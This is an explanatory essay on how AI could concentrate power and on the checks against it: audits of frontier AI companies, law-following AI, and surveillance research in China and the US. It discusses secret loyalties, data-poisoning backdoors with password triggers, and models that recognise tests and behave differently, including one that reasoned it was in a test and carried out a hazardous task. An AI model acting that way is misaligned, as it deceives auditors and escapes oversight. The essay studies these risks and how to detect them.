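Most people who hold power, including generals, billionaires and party leaders, would lose if a rival became all-powerful. They therefore have reason to resist, and more means of doing so than ordinary people have. Anyone who tried to dominate the world would also start far from that goal. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns even 1 per cent. A would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against its user.

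This protection works only if people see the threat in time, and rapid change or biased AI advisers could stop them from seeing it. Those who think a rival is about to seize power may also try to seize it first, so the fear that is supposed to prevent a scramble for power can start one. Even if the powerful restrain one another, they may protect little more than their own share. Ten companies could keep each other in check and still leave everyone else with no say in what the ten agree on.

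Ordinary politics might spread power more widely. Voters, journalists and civil society groups stand to lose influence, and they could press governments to tax the gains from automation, share them out and limit what anyone may do with a large AI workforce. 80,000 Hours thinks this response might be enough, but points out that people in authority can remove safeguards they find inconvenient. Stricter government control of AI companies can also make it easier for officials to take over, even as it hinders a takeover by executives.

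### AI in the hands of citizens

Officials and companies usually know more than the people they deal with. Page, whose essay also describes AI as a cheaper Stasi, argues that it could narrow this gap by spreading knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. A voter could ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a minister's claim and whether the minister said the opposite last year. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims. Consumers could use agents similarly when dealing with companies.

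Citizens could also use AI to monitor how politicians spend public money, a task that takes more time than most people have. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor. Its software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results.

There is some evidence that AI informs people, but it does not yet seem to do so better than older tools. Page cites *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which around 3,000 participants researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. By AISI's account, both groups gained almost exactly the same amount of knowledge. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which ChatGPT users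 learned more than people without internet help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

To give citizens more power than search engines did, AI will probably have to do some of their work for them. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 4.3 million conversations with AI systems and found political content in 3.9 per cent. In most of these political conversations, people wanted information or help with drafting a text or working with a document, and only a small minority expressed an opinion. The users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so they do not represent everyone. Still, someone who has never written a formal appeal against a benefits decision can now get a draft in a minute. That makes it easier to challenge an agency, though the agency still decides the appeal.

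People had similar hopes for earlier computers. The economist Autor (2024) recalls that in 2005 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Vietnam had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely. Autor argues that easier access to information instead gave more power and money to the experts who made decisions, because information is only an input to those decisions. AI could turn out differently because it can advise people on what to decide, but then it matters a great deal whose interests the advice serves.

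Page says his hopeful scenario depends on AI agents serving their users, and on competition and transparency limiting how far companies can shape the agents' answers. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) sets a similar condition for defending democracy, calling for systems that are explainable by design and private by default.

The evidence on persuasion shows why the condition matters. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarizes a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on how chatbots change political views. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information worked best, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. In the AISI experiment, people learned just as much from chatbots instructed to be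 persuasive, so persuasion need not make people less informed. But whoever writes a chatbot's instructions could still influence millions of users at once.

Asking a second chatbot is a weaker protection than it sounds, because chatbots can make the same errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Those errors would hamper both a citizen checking a minister's claim and a secret police force checking a suspect.

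Consumers face a similar problem, since an AI agent that shops for them might serve the seller's interests instead of theirs. The British consumer group Which? told the country's financial regulator that AI tools could steer people towards whatever earns the provider most, and that agents with a lot of personal data could make highly personalised pricing possible.

Earlier technology has helped both governments and their opponents. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the China scholar Molly Roberts recalled predictions that social media would only be good for democracy. Activists did use it to organise, but governments used it to repress them, and she expects AI to be much the same. Another guest pointed out that people's attention is still limited however much information there is. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also reject the idea that AI inherently favours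 autocracies in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. But a government can arrest an organiser the day it identifies her, while a citizen who finds a fraudulent expense claim has to interest a journalist, a prosecutor or enough voters before anything happens to the politician who filed it.

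## The case that auditing AI can offset the shift

A government that replaces officials with AI moves their work into software that outsiders may be able to examine. Advocates of auditing argue that if AI systems increasingly decide whom the police stop, who receives a benefit or which target a drone attacks, inspecting those systems is also a way to inspect how those in charge use their power.

Human accomplices are harder to examine than software. An investigator who suspects an army officer of plotting can question him a few times, but the officer can lie, refuse to answer or warn his friends. Software can keep a log of every instruction it receives. An auditor can also copy the software, give the copy the same order 10,000 times with small changes, and study its internal calculations as it responds. The software doesn't have to consent, and a well-disguised test may give no sign that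 it is a test.

Copying helps auditors in another way. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. An auditor who found the fault in one copy would have found it in all of them, whereas catching one disloyal colonel reveals little about the others. But a fault that auditors missed would also be in every copy.

Repeated testing can catch rare hidden behaviours, but not those triggered by a password that no tester knows. If a behaviour appears in a share *q* of test conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 tests would all miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. If the behaviour requires an unknown password, *q* is zero and no number of tests will expose it. Auditors therefore need to see more than a system's answers. Auditing AI also helps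 only when people use AI to exercise power. If a minister telephones an illegal order to a human subordinate, the auditors have nothing to inspect.

### How an audit proceeds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. An audit with too narrow a scope can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a company may have a well-behaved public product, internal tools with wider permissions, and a version with different guardrails for a government agency. An audit of only the public product would miss the systems that insiders and officials use, which matter most for the concentration of power. The paper therefore proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its leaders make decisions.

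Auditors then need access, which at its most limited means sending prompts and reading the answers. Deeper access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes as it responds. Training records show what data the model learned from, and records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews with staff help show whether they follow written procedures. Auditors could work on the company's premises to protect trade secrets, but the company should not be able to watch or influence their tests.

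Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months | Some internal workings, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
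| High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, very roughly, that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that one at either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. This gap is serious because an executive who planted a secret loyalty would be deceiving the auditors, and audits at the two lower levels largely rely on the company's honesty.

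Auditors should choose their own methods and, where possible, write down before testing what would count as a failure. They try to provoke bad behaviour, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are testing is the one in use. The company can correct factual errors in the draft report. The final version should record the auditors' reasoning and anything they could not examine.

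The board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The company may then have to retrain a model, withdraw it or restrict who can use it. Since AI systems change constantly, Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### What auditors would look for

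Auditors worried about the concentration of power would look for secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term only for loyalties that someone planted on purpose without disclosing them to the people who run, use or audit the model. The actor a loyalty serves is called the principal. A narrow loyalty might make the model insert one particular security flaw when given a password. A broad one would be active in every conversation, and the model would choose whatever action helped the principal most.

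In July 2025, users could see something similar in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The model consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, the behavior was not a secret loyalty by this definition, but an auditor would still want to catch it.

An auditor can test for a secret loyalty by changing a name and keeping everything else the same. For example, the auditor could give a procurement system two identical bids, one from the suspected principal's company and one from a rival, then swap the names and repeat. But the auditor must guess both the principal and the situation, and 100 possible principals in 1,000 situations make 100,000 combinations. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*,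 tests of outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That looks optimistic for narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that such tests mostly failed even when the auditor knew the principal, though checks of the training data did better.

Training data is also hard to audit. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models with up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger. Nobody could find so few documents by reading samples of a modern training set. Some data that looks harmless can also pass on a trait to a model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining tamper-proof logs, records of where data came from, tests of the finished model and monitoring once it is in use.

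Forethought also proposes giving auditors the training code and the history of changes to it. Companies could take a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its weights, and store it in several safe places. A later mismatch would reveal tampering, but this check would miss a loyalty planted during training because the fingerprinted model would already contain it.

Insiders might misuse a model that has no secret loyalty. Senior executives may be able to demand versions without guardrails, so Forethought suggests logging all use of such versions or requiring several people to approve it. Reviewers would have to look across many sessions, because single requests can seem innocent. For example, searching software for flaws is the first step in both repairing and attacking it.

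An auditor could find surveillance that exceeds the legal mandate by comparing each search in a police system with the warrant or law that was supposed to authorise it. In the Border Patrol programme, the auditor would ask why the algorithm flagged a driver and whether the agency was entitled to every record the algorithm used. These checks would miss surveillance that is lawful but newly affordable. Governments often have powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour could let them use those powers fully.

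Auditors would also look for instructions that put an office-holder above the law. They could read the standing instructions that operators give a system, then test the system with a presidential order that a court has forbidden. Such instructions might be legal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current law might allow a government to program military robots simply to follow the head of state. People can at least argue publicly about an open instruction of this kind. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical detection methods.

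### Rules to audit against

An auditor needs a standard, and the law is an obvious one. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that rigorously complies with a defined set of rules, interprets them as lawyers would, and applies them to itself as if it were a person. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from the person it works for.

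*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that requiring AI to follow the law extends an old legal principle. Employees who break the law for an employer are still responsible, which helps stop employers from using staff to do what the employers may not do themselves. Software that obeyed every order would remove this protection. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power.

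Laws written for people do not always fit software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI system, and that acts that are harmless when a person does them can do damage at machine speed or scale. For example, a million AI agents looking up everyone's public records would be conducting mass surveillance, even though a clerk who looks up one neighbour's records is only a nuisance.

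A ruler can also change the law. Davidson describes how leaders dismantle a democracy from within by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and rewriting the rules to centralise power. An AI agent that followed the new laws would help them do this, so law-following AI is a better defence against a sudden coup than against a gradual one.

Written public rules could cover some of what the law leaves out. Many developers train their models to follow a model spec, a document describing how the model should behave. Forethought proposes rules against helping anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty, and against using government AI for partisan ends. If these rules are public, outsiders can object to them and auditors can test whether the model follows them. A company can change its spec more easily than a government can change a statute, so a published history of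 changes would be useful.

### Audits with AI

AI could also help auditors examine organisations that hardly use it. Human auditors usually check a sample because they lack the time to check everything. Suppose a city makes 100,000 payments a year, 20 of them fraudulent. A random sample of 200 payments has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the fraudulent ones. Auditors do better by choosing payments that look risky, but they still leave most records unread.

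Software could read all 100,000 payments. If it caught 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest payments, it would find 18 of the 20 frauds and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A secret police force looking for organisers would also get many false alarms because its targets are rare, and each one may put an innocent person in prison. After a false alarm in an audit, someone just has to recheck an invoice, so auditors can tolerate a low threshold for suspicion.

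Brundage and colleagues want similar software to monitor AI companies between full audits and raise an alert when a system's behaviour changes. They also suggest that AI could analyze records too sensitive for human auditors to see, and give the auditors only a summary. The auditors would have to trust their own AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an AI safety filter, and it advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Using different suppliers may not be enough, because AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

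### When the audited party controls access

Critics of auditing can point out that companies decide what auditors see. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 participation was voluntary and most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They depended on the goodwill of developers, who could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. This dependence gives evaluators who expect to need access again a reason to be lenient.

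Governments could make giving auditors access a legal duty or a condition of selling to the state. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to treat it as a bad sign when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This would hurt a company that needs customers or insurance, but it would do much less to an intelligence agency that can classify its records or a president who controls the body that orders the audit.

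Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove many safeguards but thinks the safeguards would still help. Some people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, and routine audits make such chances rarer. Contracts between governments and AI companies are harder to change because both sides must agree. But governments can put heavy pressure on a supplier, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed.

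### When a system recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI figures for two older Anthropic models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being in a test without prompting just 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. Auditors who looked for signs of suspicion in the models' reasoning would have found fewer in Opus 4.6, even though it was better at spotting tests.

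A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. But suspicion did not reliably change what models did. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it went ahead with the hazardous task.

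Auditors can respond by looking inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal calculations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal calculations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Both methods require access to the model's internals. Auditors without that access may have to give up, as one outside evaluator did when it declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

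Logs of real use also help, since they record what a system did outside tests. But they come too late to prevent the first abuse, and a system secretly loyal to a coup's leaders might leave no sign of this in the logs until the coup began.

### When nobody acts on the findings

An auditor who discovers that a president's AI ignores court orders can publish a report but cannot switch the system off. Bovens describes this long-standing weakness in national audit offices, and AI does not fix it. If the president's party controls the legislature, the report may change very little.

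Some consequences could follow without a new political decision. Payments under a contract could stop when a certificate lapses, or an insurer could withdraw cover. Forethought also proposes sharing information about powerful systems with legislators from every major party, expert bodies and many of the company's employees, so that no single person could hide a finding. It suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These measures would make findings harder to ignore, but someone would still have to enforce the contract or respond to the alert.

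A finding may also come after the damage is done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a leading coding system and the developer takes nine months to notice. By then the system has written nearly all new code in the country, and nobody can tell which of it is safe.

### When auditing tools serve surveillance

The logs used to catch an executive misusing a model also record what every other employee asked it. Software that searches government databases for corrupt officials could also search them for disloyal ones. China's Zero Trust system, ostensibly an AI audit, cross-checked bank, property and family records. Most of the officials it exposed had enriched themselves, but a ruler could have used the same checks against critics.

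Defenders of auditing reply that auditors can use the tools to examine institutions without exposing everyone who deals with those institutions. Names could be removed from the logs until auditors had grounds to request one, and an independent body could hold the records. Secure computing environments can let an auditor run an approved test without seeing the underlying data. AISI and Anthropic have tried such an environment, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. These protections depend on rules about who holds the data and who can unlock it, and a government that ignored them would have a ready-made surveillance system.

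Openness can also weaken audits, because an attacker who can practise against an auditor's methods may learn to defeat them. Forethought therefore suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret, but the public would then have to trust tests that it could not inspect. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight body that audits the auditors. This would reduce the problem, but the body would itself need protection from the industry and the government.

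### Wealth that breaks no rule

Audits are less useful against wealth concentration. Auditors can catch a company that lies about its safety measures or builds a shopping agent that secretly favours its owner's products. But a company can also become enormously rich by selling a good product at a legal price, which leaves auditors with no violation to report.

Brundage and colleagues leave economic transformation outside their framework, which covers harms that auditors can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They are open to audits of broader risks and think requiring companies to disclose more could help. For instance, auditors could verify how much computing power a company controls, how much work its systems do in place of employees and where it books its profits. Tax authorities and competition regulators would find these figures valuable, especially if the companies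 would rather not publish them. A legislature would still have to decide how much wealth is too much, and then pass a tax or break up a company that had done nothing illegal.

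## Whether AI surveillance suppresses opposition, and what has limited it

What an AI surveillance system can do, how officials use it and whether it suppresses opposition are separate questions. Police may use facial recognition at every protest, for example, without making anyone less likely to protest. The effect on opposition is by far the hardest of the three to measure, because governments seldom disclose how they use surveillance and tend to install it where people are already restless.

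*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provided the first direct evidence on the political effects of AI. It found that facial recognition reduced unrest after Chinese police bought it, and that the police contracts helped the companies that won them develop more software.

### Unrest, contracts and the weather

Beraja and his co-authors matched three sets of records. The first, from a database of news reports from around the world, lists 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands for policy changes and threats to boycott. The second covers almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, taken from a database kept by China's Ministry of Finance. Police and other security bodies had awarded 28,023 of these contracts to facial-recognition firms. In one of them, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province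 of Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third is the government's register of new software, which Chinese companies must file with, and the researchers used it to count each firm's software output.

Police bought more AI after unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread in the data, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, so officials were apparently reacting to it.

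Because police buy facial recognition where people protest, a simple comparison between places could make the technology look like a cause of protest. To isolate its effect, the researchers used the weather, which made unrest more or less likely but did not depend on how the police were equipped.

Weather alone did not predict unrest well, but it mattered on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. If anger about unpaid wages is spreading across the country, for example, a thunderstorm may keep people indoors in one city while they come out in another, and officials do not control where the storm hits. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted unrest. This left them less room to pick combinations that suited their argument.

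They then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here AI is the total amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and events that affected the whole country in a particular quarter. If AI helps the police prevent unrest, *c* should be negative.

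The researchers estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in expected unrest was therefore associated with a 0.92 rise in actual unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the rise was a quarter smaller, at 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69. The table compares this result with those for other purchases.

| One standard deviation more of | Weather's effect on unrest |
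|---|---|
| Police AI | About 25% smaller |
| Police AI combined with cameras | About 62% smaller |
| AI bought by other public bodies | About 5% smaller, which could easily be chance |
| Cameras without AI | Not effectively reduced |

Purchases of facial recognition by other public bodies, such as state banks, hospitals and schools, serve as a placebo test. If unrest had fallen only because well-run local governments both like new technology and keep people content, these purchases should also have been associated with less unrest, but they had no clear effect. The result for cameras suggests that footage does little to prevent protest until software can identify the people in it.

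### How far to trust the result

The weather varied by chance, but prefectures chose how much police AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have had tougher policing in general. Beraja and colleagues tested several such alternative explanations. Places with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather, and neither did places whose leaders had better prospects of promotion and so more reason to keep order. The estimated effect of AI barely changed when they controlled for earlier police recruitment. These checks make a causal interpretation plausible, though they cannot rule out every difference between the places.

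The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main estimate is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although it is in some versions that adjust for population. Its margin of error ranges from almost no reduction to about a half.

Another difficulty is that the study counts only reported unrest, and police who can stop a protest might also be able to keep it out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. But even a perfect count of protests would not measure opposition. People who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be just as angry as before, and may be organising in private. "It suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," Beraja said in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy”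 emerges*. "Chilling" is the right word, because the data cannot show whether anyone changed their mind about the government.

The finding weakens one hopeful reading of the calibration dilemma, in which false alarms provoke enough backlash to cancel the effect of surveillance. Chinese facial recognition presumably flagged many innocent people, yet unrest still fell where the police had more of the technology. Any backlash was too small or too slow to cancel that effect by 2020, when the study period ended. Two years later, protests against the zero-covid policy spread across China despite its many cameras.

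The study is also limited by its age. Its contracts predate the wide availability of large language models and were for recognising faces, not for reading messages or linking records. Current systems can do much more, but nobody can infer from this study how much more unrest they prevent. Beraja and colleagues also caution that, while they believe AI supplies part of the Chinese government's power to coerce, they do not believe the country's political stability rests mainly on it.

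### Fewer patrols and more software

A year after buying AI, police departments were recruiting significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the little direct evidence that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on cooperation, although lower hiring doesn't necessarily mean the police force shrank.

The contracts also led the companies to produce more software. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contracts, the firms' output had not been growing unusually fast.

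A company good enough to win a police contract might have grown anyway, so the researchers also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a hospital, bank or other non-security body in an area with similar unrest. In most versions of the comparison, the firms with police contracts still grew more. They may have benefited from the money, or from access to large amounts of police data they could use to develop other products. The researchers found no sign that these firms grew at the expense of firms without contracts.

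Firms with these police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which the researchers describe as a tripling. But only 1 per cent of the firms that won such a contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so this result depends on a small number of companies. The software measure is also limited because it counts a minor tool the same as a major advance, and the researchers describe most of the products as small inventions.

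If the results for unrest and for software are both right, they form a loop. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help companies improve it, and better AI helps the police contain the next round of unrest. Economists have often argued that dictatorships are bad at innovation because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build, but a government that needs a technology to stay in power has a reason not to seize it. Fear of seizure could still outweigh the benefits, so the loop is not inevitable, but it suggests that a ruler need not choose between control and technical progress.

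### Targeted repression and backlash

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. Local governments with the new systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. A ruler who doesn't know who his opponents are may try to keep everybody content with better schools and roads. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

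However, arresting critics can provoke more dissent. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel used more than 300 million tweets and Google search data to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known online critics. They report that the prisoners mostly stopped criticising the government, but their followers criticised the ruling family more and called for a change of regime, and other prominent critics carried on.

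The Saudi and Chinese findings are compatible. Pan and Siegel measured what people wrote online after a famous person went to prison, a highly visible form of repression. Facial recognition can be used much less visibly. A protester who is warned at home the day before a march does not become a martyr, and perhaps nobody else hears about the warning. AI may therefore help governments avoid some of the backlash that public punishment provokes, although neither study tested this.

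### What American agencies can do and have done

The technology for much more intrusive surveillance already exists in democracies. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines how US federal agencies might respond to a wave of protests. In this scenario, the agencies use purchased data to connect anonymous social media accounts to home addresses. AI-run personas that have spent months posting like ordinary residents join the organisers' chat groups. By the time protesters gather, the agencies have loaded the organisers' faces into recognition systems and are ready to make mass arrests.

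This scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology it requires is already in widespread use and that only policy and budgets stand in the way. Earlier mass surveillance often failed because nobody could make sense of the data it collected. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the National Security Agency's data collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes beyond a case involving one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Language models could make such data much easier to interpret. Ball's argument establishes that such a system is feasible, but not that an agency has built one or that it would pick out the right people.

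Documented use is narrower, and much of it concerns immigration. One example is the Border Patrol's license plate readers, which led to the stop of Alek Schott. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, from leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers could identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. ICE has also bought phone location data from commercial brokers, and in 2025 it gave the data-analysis company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation.

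ICE has also sought records that people gave the government for other reasons. In 2025 it asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. It also sought data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Linking these records requires no new cameras, because people have already supplied their addresses, for example on a form they filled in to see a doctor.

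None of this shows how American surveillance affects opposition. Its main targets have been immigrants, many of whom cannot vote and have strong reasons to avoid attention. If an immigrant skips a medical appointment because ICE might see the record, a count of protests would not capture that change. The Chinese estimates do not transfer directly to the United States, where police do not face the same orders to prevent unrest and protesters can go to court.

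### Partial limits on American surveillance

Checks in the United States have restricted particular practices more often than they have ended whole programmes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's past locations from a phone company. Agencies continued to buy similar records from brokers, arguing that the ruling did not cover commercial purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to ban such purchases, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

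In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, an internal watchdog, examined the department's purchases of phone location data. ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all failed to follow privacy rules, and one employee had used the data to track co-workers. The inspector general could publish these findings and recommend changes but could not order the agencies to stop.

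Judges have been able to do more when a law already protected the records. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the IRS had probably broken confidentiality law by giving addresses to ICE, and at least temporarily blocked further sharing. Another judge first barred ICE from using Medicaid data from the states that had sued. In December 2025 he continued to protect health information but allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses, which are what an agency most needs to find someone.

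States and cities can restrict their own police but not federal agencies. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, but the ban does not stop ICE officers from using it on their phones. Illinois forbids its police from sharing plate-reader data for immigration enforcement. But in August 2025 the state's top licensing official found that Flock, which runs a large network of plate readers, had given Customs and Border Protection access to data from Illinois. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

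Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Flock's network, Britain's facial-recognition vans and the Chinese platform that flags people in Xinjiang. Centralised systems often escape formal oversight when an executive controls them, especially inside the military or security services. Fragmented systems such as Flock's, which has thousands of separate customers, are hard to oversee because responsibility is spread among many parties. Human review also failed as a safeguard when users ignored the rules. The researchers chose systems already known for surveillance or predictive policing, so their comparison helps explain how such systems escape control but cannot show how common the problem is.

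### Anthropic and the Department of War

Suppliers can also limit surveillance by refusing to sell a government what it wants, as Anthropic tried to do with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to a single contract clause.

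American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

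At a meeting on February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence business, or invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

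The government has a serious argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If every supplier could choose which lawful policies to support, elected officials would have to bargain with companies over how to govern.

Anthropic replied that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," so a promise to obey the law would permit a great deal. That could include using AI to combine records bought from data brokers. The company also doubted that Claude was reliable enough, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

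The restrictions would have been difficult to enforce anyway because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use and could not directly see what the department did with the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see them. A breach would probably have come to light only through a leak, an inspector general or a court case. Hegseth said that if Anthropic withdrew, the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

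Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's response.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under separate laws |
| April 8 | The appeals court refuses to suspend the exclusion while it considers the case |
| August 27 | The California court rules that the government acted unlawfully |
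| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair process. The entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than others of its kind. The judge agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish the company across the government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she barred the administration from enforcing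 the measures.

The appeals court considered a designation under a different statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

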